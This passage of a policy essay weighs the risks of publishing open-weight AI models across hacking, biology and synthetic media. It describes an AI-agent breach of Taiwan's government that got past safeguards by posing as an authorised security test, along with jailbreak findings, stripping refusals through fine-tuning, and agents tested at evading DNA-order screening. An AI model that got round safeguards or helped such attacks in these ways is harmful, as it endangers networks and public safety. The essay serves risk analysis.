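The most serious case people cite against open models is a four-day attack on Taiwan's government in early July 2026. The Israeli security company Dream reported it in August, after finding an archive of 1,395 files that the attackers' system had produced. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that up to eight AI agents worked at once, changed tactics when blocked, and rechecked each other's findings. They took over more than 85 government accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then moved on to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

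Dream didn't name the country, but the next day Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed attacks on government sites. The ministry gave a less dramatic account, saying that the hackers combined manual work with AI agents, according to Ynet. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream as saying that such a system takes careful adjustment and more work than just running a model.

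The evidence that open-source models carried out the attack is weaker than news reports often suggest. The attackers' two agent programs were open source, but such programs can also direct closed models. In TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck points out that Dream's report doesn't identify the model. The attackers also got past the safeguards by presenting the operation as an authorised security test. They wouldn't have needed a cover story if the model's safeguards had been removed, so they probably used a model that still had them.

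The agents didn't need any new flaws either. They got in through development pages left open, a service that accepted unsigned login tokens, and passwords based on employees' ID numbers. Hogue-Spears notes that ordinary scanners have tested thousands of pages at machine speed for twenty years, and he thinks the new part was how the agents linked one weakness to the next.

A government with trained hackers could have done all of this without AI, but it would have needed more people and time. Dream's strategy chief says such an operation used to take a sophisticated team months, though his company sells protection to governments. Attackers also used AI for this kind of work before GLM-5.2 existed. Trend Micro describes a group that used an AI agent to help break into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026.

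None of these cases shows that public weights made an attack possible, but this doesn't mean m is small. Investigators learned about two of them only because attackers left their files exposed, and a careful attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with any provider. If open-weight copies caused a sixth of the 72% rise in incidents that Kroll reported for October, they alone would have raised attacks by 12%, which is past the limit in the first example.

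### The case for models without refusals

Many people have lawful reasons to want a model that won't refuse. Hugging Face needed one in July to read an attack log. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests AI models for safety, told NPR that such models can help with security research and with catching criminals, and a terrorism researcher said the police might use one to simulate an attack. Others want one for writing fiction. In the study by Lin and colleagues, 3,446 models advertised sexual role-play and 2,369 sexual storytelling, while 413 advertised offensive security. Much of this use is legal between adults, though sexual role-play can also involve children, and abusive images raise separate problems.

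The developer of the stripping program objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. He compares a model to a search engine and says criminals will use any tool. His objection is fair when refusals block harmless fiction or history. It is less convincing for an agent that breaks into servers, because a criminal who uses a search engine still has to carry out the instructions it finds.

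Supporters of open weights also point out that closed models don't always refuse. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals on almost any subject, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. So an adversary without open weights can still misuse closed models, and only part of the misuse of stripped models counts towards m, although xAI and Google can still correct their models.

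### What publication prevented

The other number, p, covers only the harm that defenders prevent because the weights are public, which excludes much of what people credit to open release. Z.ai reported the 2,400 flaws before it published the weights of GLM-5.3. Defenders also learned little from the release that they couldn't have learned from Mythos Preview. If p counts only the value of the warning, it is close to zero, and even a small rise in attacks would outweigh it.

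The weights had more value as a tool than as a warning, for instance in Hugging Face's investigation and in the Epoch AI experiment that led Mozilla to fix another Firefox flaw. There must also be defenders who never described what they found and attackers nobody has caught. The benefits may well exceed the misuse so far, but nobody has totaled either.

The balance also changes with time. A warning is useful mainly in the months before defenders have prepared, while a copy lasts as long as somebody keeps it. Copies become less dangerous as people fix the flaws the copies can exploit, and a Llama 2 with its safeguards removed poses little threat to servers today. But a model that can break into an outdated PHP server in 2026 will still be able to in 2030 if the server's owner hasn't installed the fixes.

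## What developers and governments do to limit the danger of a release

Published weights can't be recalled, so developers have to do most of their work to prevent misuse before release. They can test what an adversary could make the model do by modifying it, train the model to have fewer capabilities that can be misused, or release it more slowly. Governments can require any of these measures, but so far they have mostly just recommended them.

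### Testing a model after hostile fine-tuning

In a worst-case test, a developer's own staff fine-tune a model to do harm and then measure what it can do. Defenders learn little about an open-weight model from an ordinary safety test, which measures how the model behaves as its developer built it, because downloaders can remove its refusals and train it further.

Before OpenAI published the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the work. In biology, the model practised tasks related to creating biological threats and could browse the web. In hacking, it practised capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find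 a hidden piece of text.

The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It might have let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models did. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish.

This was a good reason to release gpt-oss, but it is nearly the reverse of the early-warning argument. OpenAI released the weights because it had found little to warn anyone about. If the test had revealed a serious new ability, OpenAI could have warned defenders by publishing the result without releasing the weights.

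A worst-case test only shows the most dangerous capabilities its testers can draw out of a model at the time. OpenAI has more skill and computing power than almost any criminal, so it probably overestimated what a gang could have done with gpt-oss in August 2025. But the weights stay public while training methods improve. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score within about two months of publishing the model, an increase that a hostile fine-tuning test before release might have predicted.

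As far as Casper and colleagues knew when they published in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Researchers haven't agreed on how to run one. The result can change with the training data and settings, and adversaries can also merge models, compress them, or train them on another model's answers. Casper and colleagues worry that, without a common standard, developers will add superficial safeguards that pass an easy test. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also calls for developers to test models against deliberate harmful retraining before release.

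### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If a worst-case test gives a bad result, the developer can try to build a model that never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment of this kind. The team searched the training data for terms connected with biological threats and had a small language model judge many of the documents the search found. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered, and then tried to teach the models trained on filtered data the material that had been filtered out.

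The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as many as models with defences added after training did. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, add that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, but also removed many harmless documents.

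Even 10,000 steps may be a low barrier, because Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the right training text may be harder than paying for the computing, but nobody knows how much harder. The filtered models could also answer questions about biological threats when given a document containing the answer, so an adversary could get answers by connecting one to a search engine. A model that knows nothing about a subject may be worse at finding and judging sources, as a human novice is, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

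Filtering also doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace's team found one version of it ineffective in gpt-oss. They think it works best when the developer removes a whole area of science, and less well for a narrow topic or for a habit such as refusing harmful requests. Even so, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call it "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

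Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology because hacking is so close to ordinary programming. A developer can leave out specialised papers on altering viruses and still have a model that writes good software and summarises contracts. But writing good software requires knowing how programs set aside memory and what happens when an input is too long, which is most of what is needed to understand the overlong-name flaw. Removing every text that teaches this would make the model bad at programming.

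A model can also learn to hack through reinforcement learning, without being trained on text about hacking, because a computer can check within seconds whether an exploit worked, whereas checking a result in biology usually requires a laboratory experiment. An adversary who downloads a filtered model that is good at programming can therefore train it on test machines until it has learned much of what the developer left out.

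### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with strong hacking skills. When it announced the model on 24 October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related material from both the training text and the practice tasks, while keeping general programming. The Indian Express reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures.

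If they are right, the filter removed about a tenth of the model's measured ability and doubled the share of problems it failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That would slow an attacker but not stop one. K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

Filtering may work better on a model trained from scratch than it did on K3.1 Pro. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese technology news report, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further with reinforcement learning and changing parts of its design. In that case, the filter came too late to remove what K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien's team trained from scratch.

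Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, as it had promised, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Anyone with enough computing power can now try to train the missing ability back in. K3.1 Pro already solves four problems out of five, so reinforcement learning would have plenty of successes to build on. The model's size is probably a bigger obstacle to a small gang than the filter, since its 2.8 trillion weights need a large server even when compressed.

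Outside tests give more evidence about the model's refusals than about the filter. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of FAR.AI found that the model refused nearly all direct requests for harmful help, but that a simple manipulation made it comply with up to 99.4% of them. Hacktron's one failed attempt to get the model to adapt the PHP exploit is only weak evidence of a limit on its skill. UK AISI and CAISI tested the older K3 together, and NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, published the results. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Neither institute appears to have published a similar test of K3.1 Pro.

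### A rule tied to the closed frontier

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The word "absolute" makes the most capable closed models the limit, so Moonshot can keep to this rule and still publish the most dangerous model that anyone can download. Scores that IT之家 printed, which appear to be Moonshot's own, suggest that it may have done so.

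| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 100 | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4 | 15.0 |

K3.1 Pro ranks below all three closed models and well above GLM-5.3, which caused much alarm in August. On Moonshot's internal test, an updated version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 85.7%, higher than the filtered K3.1 Pro. If the weights of that version are also public, an attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can use DeepSeek's model instead, which is one reason for a developer to doubt that filtering alone achieves much.

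The limit also rises whenever closed models improve. On 1 December UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they did so in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a badly configured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Still, Moonshot's rule would now let it publish weights capable of the same attack.

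OpenAI's customers can't use Astra that way unless they get past its safeguards, but someone with the weights could. A rule that compares only the models' abilities therefore leaves out much of the marginal risk. Moonshot's rule does exclude one version of the early-warning argument, in which a developer releases a model with an ability nobody has seen so that defenders learn about it, because a closed developer will always have had the ability first, though it may not have told anyone.

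### What filtering takes from defenders

Moonshot also argues that open weights improve security, because more organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. But filtering out an ability to hinder attackers also takes it away from defenders, so a hospital that checks its systems with K3.1 Pro will presumably miss some flaws that the unfiltered version would have found.

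Filtering can be worse for defenders than refusals. A security team, like an attacker, can use a model whose refusals someone has removed, but it can't easily add knowledge the model never had. When Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to read an attack log, they needed a model that recognised exploit code, the kind of material a cyber filter removes.

Ideally, a developer would release a model that can find flaws but not exploit them. When Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, the model also became much better at exploiting them, which suggests that the two skills are hard to separate. Defenders also often need a working exploit to show a sceptical maintainer that a flaw is real.

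Whether a filter helps overall depends on whether it hinders attackers more than defenders. Suppose that an unfiltered release would let defenders prevent 10% of the damage from attacks but would raise attacks by 15%. Damage would then be 1.15 × 0.90, or 103.5% of its level without the release. If a filter halved both effects, damage would be 1.075 × 0.95, or about 102%, so the release would still do harm, but less. The filter makes the release worthwhile only if it cuts misuse by a larger proportion than it cuts protection. If it limited the rise in attacks to 4% and defenders still prevented 5% of the damage, the total would be about 99%.

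No one has measured these effects for K3.1 Pro. An intelligence service or a company like Cisco could afford to retrain the model. Small gangs and small hospitals mostly have to use what they download, so a filter affects them most. Gangs probably lose more than hospitals do if the model is worse at writing exploits, because few hospitals would have run it at all, but this is a guess about who uses the model.

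A developer could get around this problem by publishing filtered weights for everyone and giving vetted defenders the unfiltered model through a monitored service. Moonshot evidently has an unfiltered version, since it tested one. Most defenders would then have access to a stronger model than the public one, but a power company that keeps its systems off the internet would still have only the weaker model.

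### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also train a model on unfiltered data and then train it to lose the dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Making the unlearning last is difficult. In one approach, the training program repeatedly copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for harm, and measures how fast the dangerous ability comes back. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would work more slowly.

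Efforts to make models resist harmful fine-tuning haven't worked well so far. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can undo ordinary safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Researchers who design more resistant methods often claim that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other teams attack those models, the best resist for only several hundred steps. One likely reason is that each method trains against a narrow range of attacks, so an attacker who changes the data or the settings may succeed. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

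Some researchers have instead tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures. The false information doesn't reliably carry over to the model's answers to related questions, and it can disrupt the model's other knowledge. It would also be a hazard for defenders, who might not realise that the model's confident answers were wrong.

People can undo any safeguard in a model's weights with enough data and training, so Casper and colleagues think developers can only hope to make this laborious. That could still help against people with little skill or patience, but less against a group that publishes its results, since one successful attempt gives everyone else a model to download.

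Better tamper resistance would also weaken the case for open weights as a tool for defenders. If a developer could build refusals that nobody could remove, an open-weight model would refuse to help a company investigate a break-in, just as the closed models refused to help Hugging Face. The company could still run the model on its own servers, but couldn't use it for the investigation.

### Releasing in tiers or stages

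OpenAI made an early attempt at staged release with GPT-2, which it opened over nine months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a more demanding approach, in which a developer opens a model only as far as its risk assessment supports. The developer would publish the weights if there was credible evidence that it could control the risks, and would otherwise restrict access or withhold the model.

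This puts the burden of proof on the developer, while the early-warning argument tends to put it on those who want to keep the weights private. Özcan and colleagues also say waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. They therefore reject the idea that society should learn about dangerous models from the first incidents of misuse.

Their proposal needs rules that most developers accept, and they found none. One company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing. Even a company with its own safety framework may not show that it followed the framework. Meta, for example, published Llama 4 without releasing an assessment of the model against its framework.

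A delay before publication is easier to arrange. Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3, and Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for about twelve days before publishing the weights. During the delay, a developer can see how customers use the model and can still change or withdraw it. But twelve days isn't long enough for much outside testing. FAR.AI published its findings on K3.1 Pro five days after the weights came out. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came nearly five weeks after Z.ai announced the model, when the weights had been public for almost three weeks. A delay of five or six weeks might have let Z.ai act on the results before publishing the weights.

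Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to offer partial access in the meantime. A developer could let outsiders fine-tune the model on its servers without restricting their training data, to see what they try to turn it into. It could also publish some of the model's layers and keep the rest on its own machines. That slows the model down, because the two parts must exchange data for every token, and researchers don't know how easily someone could reconstruct the missing layers. Or it could publish encrypted weights, so that the model works only on inputs the developer has also encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion.

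### What governments have decided

The American government considered restricting open weights in 2024. A July report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on powerful models with widely available weights or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of growing risk and be ready to act. President Biden had requested the report in an executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

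In June 2026 Trump signed his own order, which set up a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August officials told American AI companies in a private meeting that the programme would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Amodei had wanted mandatory tests for both open and closed models.

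Oddly, the government reviews closed models, which a developer can still correct after release, but exempts open-weight models, which nobody can recall. One practical reason is that the US government can't make a Chinese company submit a model before release, and the company has little reason to volunteer. Once the weights are public, government testers don't need permission, and CAISI has tested several Chinese models this way. Defenders can learn from these tests what to prepare for, but attackers already have the model by the time the results come out.

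American policy could still change. The Straits Times reports that some officials have considered restricting open-weight models. It also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent agency to oversee safety reviews, in which companies would have a large say. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said at a conference in August that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. He also said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI.

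The European Union's written rules go further. Its AI Act exempts some open models from paperwork, but not those it classes as posing a systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because nobody can easily monitor an open-weight model after release, the code focuses on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and telling later users about the risks. Mistral AI reportedly agreed to follow the code. These measures don't prevent people in Europe from downloading models posted elsewhere.

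China's choices probably matter most now, since Chinese companies publish so many of the leading open-weight models. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover open and closed models but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls aimed at hacking. According to The Indian Express, the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to write or mutate malware, and restrict exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for public comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro.

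The effect of the controls depends largely on whether publishing weights on an American site would count as exporting them. If it would not, the controls may affect specialised hacking tools but not general models such as GLM-5.3. If it would, Chinese developers might have to filter their models, as Moonshot did, or keep the most capable ones in China. Developers elsewhere could then no longer assume that a Chinese company would soon publish a model comparable to any they held back.

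## Does the argument hold for biology and synthetic media?

China's draft export controls concern hacking, and so does most of the evidence on whether released weights help defenders. Software suits defenders unusually well. A programmer can use a model to find a flaw before a criminal uses the same model to exploit it. Copying her fix to a million computers takes almost no effort, and their owners can install it. These conditions often fail even in software, as they did for many owners of outdated PHP servers in October. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the same conditions would hold in other fields, and they mostly don't hold for a model that helps someone make a dangerous virus or a convincing fake photograph.

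### Why there is no patch for a virus

A vaccine is the closest thing to a patch for a disease. It has to be designed, tested on people, manufactured and given to each person separately, and some people will refuse it. Regulators authorised the first widely tested Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was very fast for a vaccine, but the official death count had already reached about 1.5 million.

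Stockpiles are quicker to use, but a government can only stockpile against diseases it expects. The doses expire, and a vaccine for one virus may do little against an altered version. Bengio and colleagues list defences that would also work against an unexpected disease, such as antiviral drugs that act on many viruses, wider surveillance for outbreaks, and measures that reduce the spread of infection indoors. But drug trials take years, and buildings have to be refitted one at a time.

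AI can speed up some of this work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how protein language models, which learn from protein sequences, helped researchers during the Covid-19 pandemic to develop vaccines and treatments faster and to predict how the virus might escape immunity. But a better design doesn't much shorten a clinical trial or the time it takes to build a factory. Suppose a country needs five years to improve its defences and a model shortens that by three months. By the rule from the worked example, publishing the weights would be better than an announcement only if adversaries were going to get the ability within three months anyway.

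Failing to stop an attack is also much worse in biology. A contagious virus spreads without further effort by the person who released it, whereas a hacker has to break into each new network, though software can do some of the work. One successful release could therefore do more harm than hundreds of failed or minor attacks. Because the first biological incident could be a disaster, lawmakers may not get the early warning that some people hope small incidents with open-weight models will provide.

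### Screening DNA orders

One biological defence, the screening of DNA orders, can be updated like software. A person who has designed a dangerous sequence on a computer still needs physical DNA, and many would have to order it from a company. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point. Companies can check orders with screening programs, which largely compare each order with sequences known to be dangerous. A developer that finds a weakness in its screening program can fix it, and every seller that uses the program can install the new version.

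AI models may be able to find such weaknesses. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released with the American company's first open-weight model, describes a test of 13 open-weight models as agents that try to get DNA orders past screening programs. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%, while Reflection's Beam averaged 27.9%. The test had only ten target sequences, AI judges scored the attempts, and nobody ordered any DNA, so the scores don't show that a real seller would have accepted the orders.

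A company that screens DNA orders could use the same kind of test to improve its screening program. But it could do that with a closed model under a restricted release, and there are few enough of these companies for a developer to vet them all. A better program also won't catch orders placed with sellers who don't screen, or DNA that a laboratory makes itself on a benchtop machine.

### A trial with 153 beginners

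How much danger a released model adds depends first on whether it helps people do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

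For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants in both groups worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. They had no instructions and had to choose their own materials. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
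| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the main measure could easily be due to chance. The people with AI did better at growing cells, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

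The participants' experiences help explain the small effect. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and materials to use, and beginners couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

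This is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no dangerous help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Why the trial doesn't settle what 2026 models do

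The participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Open-weight models now do very well on written tests of the relevant knowledge. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, a score of 31% beats the median expert answering questions in their own field. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison scored higher than that, between 48.3% and 61%.

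Such scores can exaggerate the danger, because models were already outscoring experts on similar tests when the trial took place. A beginner may not know what to ask, even when the same model would give an expert a useful answer. But this problem should shrink as people get used to working with AI, and as models learn to guide users through a task without needing the right question first. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, partly because someone could connect a model to better software or automated laboratory equipment.

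Beginners gain much more on tasks they can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a human user, so users weren't getting the most out of them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

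Tests of planning give mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several studies of whether AI helps people with tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A 2024 OpenAI study with 100 participants found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit. Anthropic later reported that people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as well with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier trials of this kind had only 8 to 10 participants.

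People also disagree about how much the difficulty of laboratory work protects us. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks, and that laboratory skill is still a substantial barrier. According to a later analysis they cite, this barrier is overstated, and current leading models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus. A beginner might still fail with accurate guidance, and nobody appears to have published a trial like Hong's with 2026 models.

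Complete beginners may also be the wrong people to study. Chan and colleagues expect that someone with basic university training in biology could gain more, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. An organised group can also divide the work among people with different skills. These people are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, and a trial that excludes anyone with more than two weeks' experience provides little evidence about them.

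### Greenblatt's case for accepting the danger

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that releasing open-weight models that can help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year, on average, than if only well-protected closed models had this ability. He made the estimate in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025), written after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had the ability.

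Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt puts the deaths from Covid-19 at about 30 million and thinks open-weight models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 from pandemics of that size alone would take an increase of about a third of a percentage point. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, because it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent people want to commit such an attack. A reader calculated from the average since 1900 that epidemics should already be expected to kill about 2.4 million people a year, so Greenblatt's 100,000 would be an increase of about 4%.

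Greenblatt values the lives lost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of releasing the weights are that large. He still thinks release would probably do more good than harm at this level of ability, because he sees a roughly 30% chance of AI systems taking control from humanity and thinks open weights make that less likely. Researchers outside the AI companies can retrain the models and study their internal workings, and the public becomes more aware of what AI can do. He adds that greater awareness could help prevent a small group from using AI to seize power.

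Greenblatt grants that release has value as a warning, but the warning is about powerful AI in general and doesn't protect anyone from the virus. He also thinks early incidents could make things worse, because a widely publicized attack could inspire others, as mass shootings have done in the United States. Publicity about GPT-2's risks had a similar but much milder effect.

Greenblatt's conclusion depends on a very small effect on a very large risk. He expects AI to kill about 20% of people on average across the possible futures he considers, or about 1.6 billion of those alive today. 100,000 deaths are about one part in 16,000 of that. If a year of open releases cut the larger risk by more than that proportion, it would prevent more deaths than it caused, but if it raised the risk by the same proportion, it would double the harm. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights might raise the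 risk by helping outside researchers make AI more capable. Nobody can measure effects this small, so a developer can't use the calculation to decide what to do without already trusting Greenblatt's judgment about whether open releases raise or lower the risk.

He doesn't campaign for release himself, because it would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against it at this level either. He would change his mind about models that could:

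- speed up progress in AI methods by about half
- copy themselves and survive without human help
- greatly accelerate research into new biological weapons

The case for release would also be weaker if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

Greenblatt wants any company that releases such a model to remove virology data from its training and to push for better DNA screening. He thinks much better screening software and strict identity checks on customers could remove most of the risk as long as models help only amateurs. The US government first published voluntary screening guidance for DNA sellers in 2010, so defenders have had plenty of warning but have lacked the will or money to act on it. Developers have given more recent warnings without releasing weights. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to closed models because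 their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern.

Reflection AI did not follow the advice about training data very closely. It removed personal data and sexual content from Beam's training text and said filters tailored to particular harms would come later. It rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning that the model doesn't materially add to the danger from similar open-weight models. That may well be true, since Beam scored 61% on the pathogen test and GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%. But such comparisons let the total risk grow over a series of releases, and in biology defenders can do much less between releases to reduce it.

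### Do released generators help people detect fakes?

In synthetic media, defenders can at least copy a detector for free, and a platform that has trained a good one can run it on millions of images. Zellers and colleagues argued in 2019 that releasing a fake-news generator was the best way to get a good detector, and recent work on images partly supports them.

A detector trained on one generator's output often fails on another's. *SciFigDetect* (2026) reports that a detector trained on scientific figures from Google's Nano Banana was 97.57% accurate on that generator's figures but only 28.40% accurate on figures made with OpenAI's GPT. Training on both generators raised the best detector's average accuracy to 95.58%, though this is little evidence of how it would do on a third. Both generators are closed, so the researchers needed only samples of their output, not their weights.

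The weights do allow a more thorough method. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, changed the internal workings of a generator to make realistic images that were hard for their detector to classify, then trained the detector on those images. This made the detector better at recognising images from generators it had not been trained on. Someone trying to evade a detector could presumably use the same method to find images that get past it.

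Defenders may not need the newest weights to detect synthetic images. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) presents a detector trained only on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight generator from 2022. On a test of nine newer generators, including Midjourney and FLUX, it did better on average than the earlier detectors in the comparison. So an old release can help defenders for years. This is a reason to keep existing weights available, but it gives a developer little reason to publish a new generator.

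Detectors also do worse outside the laboratory. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that people had used to support false claims about public events, along with 638 genuine photographs. All ten specialised image detectors did worse on this collection than their average on eight standard tests. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors in the study classified the image as real. Most detectors missed small edits to photographs even when they had correctly accepted the original.

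Fine-tuned copies also make detection harder, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. The image studies mostly compare generators from different makers, so they don't show how much fine-tuning a single generator would affect detection. Cao and colleagues note that detectors get worse even when someone only changes a generator's settings, so fine-tuning probably makes them worse too. Even defenders who train on their own fine-tuned copies can't anticipate all the copies that other people will make.

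Labelling images at the source is no more reliable with open weights. A developer can build in a watermark, a hidden signal that marks an image as AI-made, but whoever runs the generator may be able to switch it off. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can remove or forge these signals with fairly simple editing.

Even a perfect detector wouldn't protect everyone. A platform controls what appears on its own pages, but it can't check private video calls. A label added a day after a fake has spread may not change many minds.

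### Abusive images

The strongest evidence of harm from modified open-weight models concerns sexual abuse images of children. According to Bengio and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such material with AI. The fourth premise of the early-warning argument requires this kind of misuse to be small. In hacking cases, by contrast, investigators have rarely been able to say whether a criminal used an open-weight model.

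The first premise is doubtful too. Closed image services can filter requests, check the images they produce and report users to the police. Some people get around these measures, but offenders would have less reason to rely on modified open-weight models if closed services were as useful to them.

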